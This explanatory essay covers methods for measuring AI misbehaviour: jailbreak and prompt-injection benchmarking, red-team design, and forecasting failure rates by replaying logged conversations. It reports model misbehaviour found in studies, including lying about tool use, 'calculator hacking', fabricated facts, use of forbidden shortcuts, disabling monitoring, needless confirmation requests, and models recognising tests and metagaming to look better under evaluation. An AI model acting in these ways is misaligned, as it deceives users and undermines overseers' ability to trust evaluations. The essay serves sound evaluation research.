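Repetition can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. In a large comparison of attack methods, the best one had a success rate of 88% against Llama 2 7B, an early open model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without any attack, sampled 50 varied responses to each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. They used a different grader, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the original request.

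In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number of attempts. In their original set-up, one method beat the other by 32 percentage points. They then allowed both methods five responses per goal and cut the leading method from five separate searches to one. The leading method fell behind by 50 points. Because they made the two changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the response limit.

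The grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues counted successes for another method on 96.0% of goals when a program only checked for phrases typical of a refusal, but on 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes only restated the request. Repeated attempts make such mistakes worse, because each harmless answer is another chance for the grader to count a false success.

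Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of each model's answers. But it measures a success rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it misses more successful attacks on the first and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second. The researchers recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

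The goals need checking too. One benchmark listed ten requests as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about a model's safety.

Two system cards from September 2026 come closer to a valid comparison. The security firm Gray Swan tested both companies' models with prompt-injection attacks from its public competitions. Over 15 attempts, the attacks' success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The lists of attacks differed slightly (1,804 and 1,810 attacks), and so did the safeguards. In 23% of the runs, Anthropic's safeguards switched the task from Fable 5.1 to an older model. Gray Swan had also selected attacks that worked on several models, and Anthropic notes that models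 do worse if participants targeted them when devising the attacks. The gap is wide enough that the order is probably right, but the eightfold ratio is less certain because Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

Even one company's figures can measure different things. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the prompt injections in an internal test, averaged over single queries. In its tests of longer conversations, a model counts as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A 0.21% failure rate per query would mean a 3.1% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts, so readers need to know how each figure was scored before comparing them.

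### Many testers or a few experts

A red team with a fixed budget must choose between breadth and depth. Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts two 50-hour plans, one with 50 testers who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack and one with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The larger group is more likely to notice an unexpected kind of weakness. The experts produce harder attacks, which are needed to distinguish between models that resist all the easy ones.

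The two plans also support different claims if nobody succeeds. Assuming the testers are a random sample from some pool, the 95% upper bound on the share of that pool who could break the model in an hour is 5.8%. For the five experts, the bound on the share who could do it in ten hours is 45%. If each expert tried a different kind of attack, there is only one trial of each kind, and the bound for each is 95%. Longer expert testing can uncover a serious weakness, but if only a few experts try and all fail, the true success rate could still be high.

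Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a written specification that lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of cases for each, their intended difficulty and the scoring rules. This resembles a stratified design without traffic weights. Readers can see from it what the red team tried, but an average across the categories doesn't estimate the error rate in deployment, because the designers chose the proportions. The cases should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

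### When a red team finds nothing

If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur explains that this bound applies only to the distribution that produced the prompts. The failures could be concentrated in inputs that users send often but the test almost never includes. Without an assumption that links the test to real use, the result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

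How much a null result tells us also depends on how well the red-team campaign distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, which a high attack success rate alone doesn't show. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

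Kaur therefore wants testers to use a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, and to report how often they succeed against it. Diagnostic researchers similarly measure a test's sensitivity on patients known to have the disease. In one OpenAI test, for example, the company placed tempting but forbidden shortcuts in very difficult security tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. The older model's behaviour shows that the test can detect the problem, which makes Astra's zero stronger evidence than it would be alone. OpenAI still cautions that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use, and a positive control that doesn't recognise the test won't reveal this.

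Companies often report null results by describing the effort spent testing instead of giving a success rate. Anthropic says that one outside group spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without getting a working cyberattack from that model alone. Dividing three by 6,500 would suggest a success rate below 0.05%, but Anthropic is right not to calculate a rate, because the requests weren't independent trials. The count of zero also depends on how success is defined, because in four sessions the testers got a working attack with the help of a second, weaker model.

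Outsiders may also get around safeguards that the company's testers could not, or claim to have done so. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, an earlier model, a hacker claimed to have got around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle unless the company published its criteria for a successful jailbreak before the release.

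### Why look for the worst case

Representative sampling is a poor way to find weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Even a large random sample of conversations may contain no serious attacks. Attackers also choose their inputs, so an input's rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection. For a harm that only has to happen once, the number of attackers matters more than the number of conversations. If 200 capable people try and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

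Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which doesn't measure how common a failure is. One reproducible failure is enough to show that the failure is possible and to let the developer start fixing it. They criticize converting red-teaming results into rates and comparing those rates.

Other fields run unrepresentative tests for similar reasons. Financial regulators calculate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical severe recession, and they don't need to know how likely that recession is. The result helps them decide how much capital the bank must hold.

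Dose-finding studies are the closest equivalent to red-teaming in drug development. In a common design, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, the next three receive the same dose. The researchers stop raising the dose once two patients at the same level have had severe side effects. They want to find the highest tolerable dose, so they don't treat the share of patients harmed as the rate to expect in ordinary practice.

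Red-team results can be plotted like a drug's dose-response curve, with the attacker's effort, in attempts, hours or money, as the dose. A curve of success against effort is more useful than a single rate because it shows how much work an attack takes. In its test with 200 attempts per scenario, Anthropic describes its assumptions about the attacker as "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying. Effort is a less consistent measure than a drug dose, because a skilled attacker achieves more in an hour and a newly discovered method can let attackers succeed with an amount of effort that was recently too little.

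### From attack success to a deployment rate

To convert red-team results into a deployment rate, a developer also needs to know how often people attack the system. If attacks of kind j make up a share aⱼ of conversations and succeed with probability sⱼ, they add

Σ aⱼ × sⱼ

to the overall failure rate. Suppose that 9 in 100,000 conversations are crude attacks that succeed 1% of the time and 1 in 100,000 is a skilled attack that succeeds 30% of the time. Successful attacks then occur in about 0.4 of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who applied an expert red team's 30% to all ten attacks would get 3 per 100,000, almost eight times too many.

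The shares have to come from a probability sample of real traffic. Because attacks are rare, a simple random sample would have to be very large, so the developer would probably sample by risk score instead. But an attack that succeeds by looking innocent may get both a low risk score and a clean label. Attackers also retry, so a few persistent accounts can supply most of the attacks. The developer should therefore calculate the uncertainty by account instead of by conversation.

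Public data are little help so far. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. So the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

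Chouldechova and colleagues describe a simpler method that draws the goals from harmful requests users have sent. The success rate then measures how often the model complies with such requests, and multiplying it by their share of traffic gives a deployment rate. For a new model, the developer has to rely on requests sent to an earlier one, and those requests can't include the methods that attackers will invent for the new model. If a successful method spreads online, both the number of attacks and their success rate may rise within days, so the estimate needs a date and regular updates.

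## Predicting deployment rates by replaying real conversations

Before a release, a developer has no log of the new model's answers, but it has the prompts people sent to the previous model, and people will probably keep sending similar ones. In *deployment simulation*, the developer gives the new model the opening part of those logged conversations and counts the failures in its answers. Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases of ChatGPT models by comparing the predicted failure rates with the rates they measured after release.

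### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers sample user messages uniformly from the old model's log. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. If a user asked GPT-5.2 a question, got an answer and wrote back "are you sure?", GPT-5.4 would see all three messages and respond to the last.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the researchers' list, and they add any important ones. They fix a grading prompt for each kind, and a language model uses it to label every reply. The researchers freeze the share of replies flagged as their forecast. After release, they apply the same prompts to a sample of the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

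Because the grader is the same before and after release, its false flags count toward both the forecast and the measured rate. The two can therefore match closely even if both are well above the true rate.

The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do several turns later. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

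### What the replay leaves out

As mentioned earlier, the ChatGPT data excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. The main study also left out employees' chats and the coding agent Codex.

Clinical trials also exclude some patients, often to protect them from harm or to get a clearer result. OpenAI's exclusions were partly for privacy and partly because its software couldn't yet process attachments. Either way, the result describes only the cases that remain. In the opening example of the 1,000 prompts, the model failed twelve times as often on long documents as on short questions. Users often attach long documents, so a replay with these exclusions would miss many of them.

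Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal this gap, because the researchers filtered the new model's traffic in the same way. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 30% of use and fail three times as often as the rest. The overall failure rate would then be 60% higher than the forecast, even if the forecast exactly matched the rate measured in the filtered traffic after release. A trial report normally states how many candidates each criterion removed, and a developer could report the same counts for conversations.

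### Was the direction right?

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others cover misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool.

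They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other relies on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. These adversarially selected prompts exist for nine of the disallowed-content categories. With three changes of model, that gives 27 cases in which both methods predicted whether a rate would rise or fall:

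| Actual change in the rate | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The study's best-known result, 92% against 54%, comes from the first row. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than random guessing, although some of those changes may be due to chance.

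The gap in the first row comes from only two categories. The methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, three on extremism and two on violent wrongdoing, and the simulation was right in all five. No model failed on any challenging extremism prompt, so those prompts couldn't indicate a direction, and the researchers counted them as wrong in all three cases. Some of the simulation's correct predictions also involved small changes. For extremism in GPT-5.4, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, or one more failure per 200,000 replies.

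A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a more useful figure is how often the simulation is right when it predicts such a change. By the rounded rates in the paper, it predicted a change that large in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of them. That is still good, though the 12 predictions aren't independent, because the same nine categories recur in all three comparisons.

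Adversarially selected prompts predict rates badly because the selection determines how often models fail on them. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime. To predict rates from such results, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the test scores and actual rates of the three earlier models. The line gave 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 11.4. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, so predictions from challenging prompts might improve with data from more releases.

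Such prompts are still useful for improving a model. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in a long-running agent, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

### The preregistered test

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule before they looked at the outcomes. They measured the actual rates from 7 to 21 days after release.

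They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The researchers calculated the difference between two methods' scores in each category and averaged the differences. If neither method is better, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. They therefore tried every combination of signs (about a million for 20 categories) and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did. This share is the p-value.

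The first forecasts date from 6 March 2026, before the release. The researchers then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. Once they had seen them, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines. The p-values changed considerably:

| | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
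|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation therefore did not show an overall improvement over the previous-rate method, which assumes that nothing will change. One of the errors had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the previous-rate method look worse than it was. The p-value for the comparison with challenging prompts is still below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes.

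Trial statisticians may also amend a plan while the outcomes are hidden, so the April forecasts fairly test the improved method. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a forecast like the one from 6 March, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

Press coverage can give a more favorable impression. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but not the failed comparison with the previous model's rates. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning that the ones it used date from after the release.

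### One forecast that was 21 times too low

A few categories decided the comparison with the previous model's rates. The table gives six of the 20, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
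| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases and the observed rate of 35.2 is about 70, so chance can't explain the gap. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The 12 out of 13 result doesn't reflect this failure, because there were no challenging prompts for calculator hacking.

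The simulation predicted deployment rates better than the previous model's rates did in 11 of the 20 categories. Its loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and its loss on calculator hacking then made its average score worse. The other 17 categories made little difference. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the test can't rule out a real advantage for either method.

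Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

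The simulation was better than the previous-rate method in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly because the previous-rate method assumes no change, so it must do badly when the change is large. But developers can never use that method to foresee a change, and the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. For a release decision, this seems a better reason to use the simulation than its average score.

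### Imperfect replay and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use or because users' conversations change. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the actual rates, apart from chance, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay. The difference between GPT-5.4's error rates when replaying its own conversations and when replaying GPT-5.2's comes from the change in users' conversations.

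The two errors multiply, so they can offset each other. If the replay halves a rate while the change in traffic doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck. For GPT-5.4, the largest error from changed traffic was a factor of about 2.5, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was replay software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software.

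This is more encouraging than the reverse, because a developer can improve the replay but can't control what users will ask. A developer can also check the replay before release by using the current model to replay its own conversations.

Such a check can also improve the forecast. For harassment, the replay gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, about a third below the actual rate of 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Scaling GPT-5.2's actual rate by the ratio of the two replay rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the replay's 36.5. Across the nine categories with published replay rates for both models, this adjustment reduces the typical error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25. This is an after-the-fact calculation on only a few categories, and it made some forecasts worse. But errors common to both replays cancel out, as they do with a control group.

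OpenAI has since adopted a similar comparison in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07%) and roughly 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

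When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour. Some of the errors for misleading behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

### Which weeks to replay

The traffic error depends on when the conversations took place. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the holidays, while the researchers measured GPT-5.4's actual rates from 12 to 26 March.

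Williams and colleagues had chosen a long period to get a broad mix of conversations. But rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the quarter of categories with the most variation. They now think the most recent conversations may be a better choice.

Whichever weeks are sampled, conversations with an older model can't include uses that only a new model makes possible. If GPT-5.4 had been the first model able to edit video, nobody would have asked GPT-5.2 to do it. The forecasts also covered successive models in one series, where use probably changes less than after a major new feature. In April, when OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay conversations from GPT-5.4, it warned that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time.

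Changes to that processing can make it impossible to check the forecasts. In July, OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates because it had since changed the simulation so much. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old version of the software and running it again after release. Otherwise the forecasts lose one of their main advantages over benchmark scores, which is that anyone with the data can check whether they were right.

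### Behaviours that nobody has listed

The 20 forecasts cover known kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also predicted that an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would find no new kinds above a stated rate, and the audit found no new kinds.

They calculated that rate by assuming that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that the audit always finds a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. Keeping the chance of missing any kind to at most 5% then means that each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In 700,000 cases, a behaviour meets this limit if its rate is at least 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, which is an average of 20 appearances.

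The assumption that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times is hard to justify. If it detected only behaviours that appeared at least 100 times, the limit would be about 0.018%, six times as high. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release when applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that was the most common misbehaviour in the study. A single success is compatible with an audit that finds as few as 5% of new behaviours. Planting several artificial misbehaviours in the sample, some of them subtle, would test the audit much better.

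The limit also applies to the sample of real conversations after release. Before release, the developer has only the replayed conversations. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With 200,000 replays, a behaviour at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing. Under the same assumptions, the limit for finding new behaviours would be 1 in 10,000. Rarer failures require the weighted sampling and extrapolation described earlier, and OpenAI recommends continuing to use red-teaming and targeted tests for them.

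### Recognising a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or acts against their wishes.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

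| | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The copy classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. When the copy misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework. Ordinary tests were easy to spot because of formats such as exam-style questions.

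Newer results are less clear. In September, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks and found signs of test recognition in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original replies came from several models, so the replay may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and replayed traffic, which it regards as support for the method. But GPT-6 Astra showed signs of test recognition about 13 times as often as the original traffic, which is a reason to keep checking for it, even if replay is more realistic than an ordinary test.

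Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a similar problem with six artificial environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how long the model reasoned. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Clinical trials are only a loose parallel. Patients who know that researchers are watching them may take their pills more regularly or report fewer symptoms, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. But both groups in a randomised trial know they are in a trial, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them. A single error rate has no comparison group to cancel the effect, and comparing two models may not cancel it if they recognise tests at different rates, as Astra and Sol did. Blinding doesn't solve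 the problem, because patients still know they are in a trial even if they don't know which treatment they are receiving. An AI developer can try to hide the test itself, which trial researchers usually can't do because patients have to give consent.

### Replaying agents with simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict, such as data loss.

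Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, sampled uniformly from tasks whose full code state they could recover. The second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

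To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the second model had no such help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

These results show that simulated tools can look realistic to a particular judge. In OpenAI's later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuation won 42% of the time in July and 42.6% in September. The original conversation also helps the simulator least when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to occur in those cases.

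The September test replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor looked for severe misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. It flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. The overall reduction was similar, at 57%, when tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test were excluded, but Astra's reasoning may not reveal every such case.

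OpenAI treats these figures as evidence about risks inside the company, because its employees use coding agents differently from customers. The earlier replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. This comparison is a useful check on the direction and rough size of a change, but it is less formal than the preregistered test for GPT-5.4.

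### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in it used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

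In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The predicted rates correlated with the actual rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An outside evaluator could therefore distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, but usually not 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although nobody could have seen that behaviour in the original chats.

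In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, WildChat's prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Elsewhere they give an average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, which include these six. Both figures can be right only if the errors were averaged differently, because a few enormous errors can dominate an ordinary mean. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't use WildChat to predict how often an agent will misbehave, because its chats are old and short. About two-thirds of the sampled chats have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

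Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and OpenAI's grader uses that reasoning to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat makes it possible to compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because the WildChat test measures something that matters in high-stakes situations or because Petri's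 overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking when used as the judge.

A ranking of models does not give their actual rates, and the other companies' rates were not available to check the ranking. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict OpenAI's models better than those of other companies. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test this by comparing replays of public chats with their own private logs. Such a comparison would show how far the public forecasts were from the real rates without revealing any conversations.
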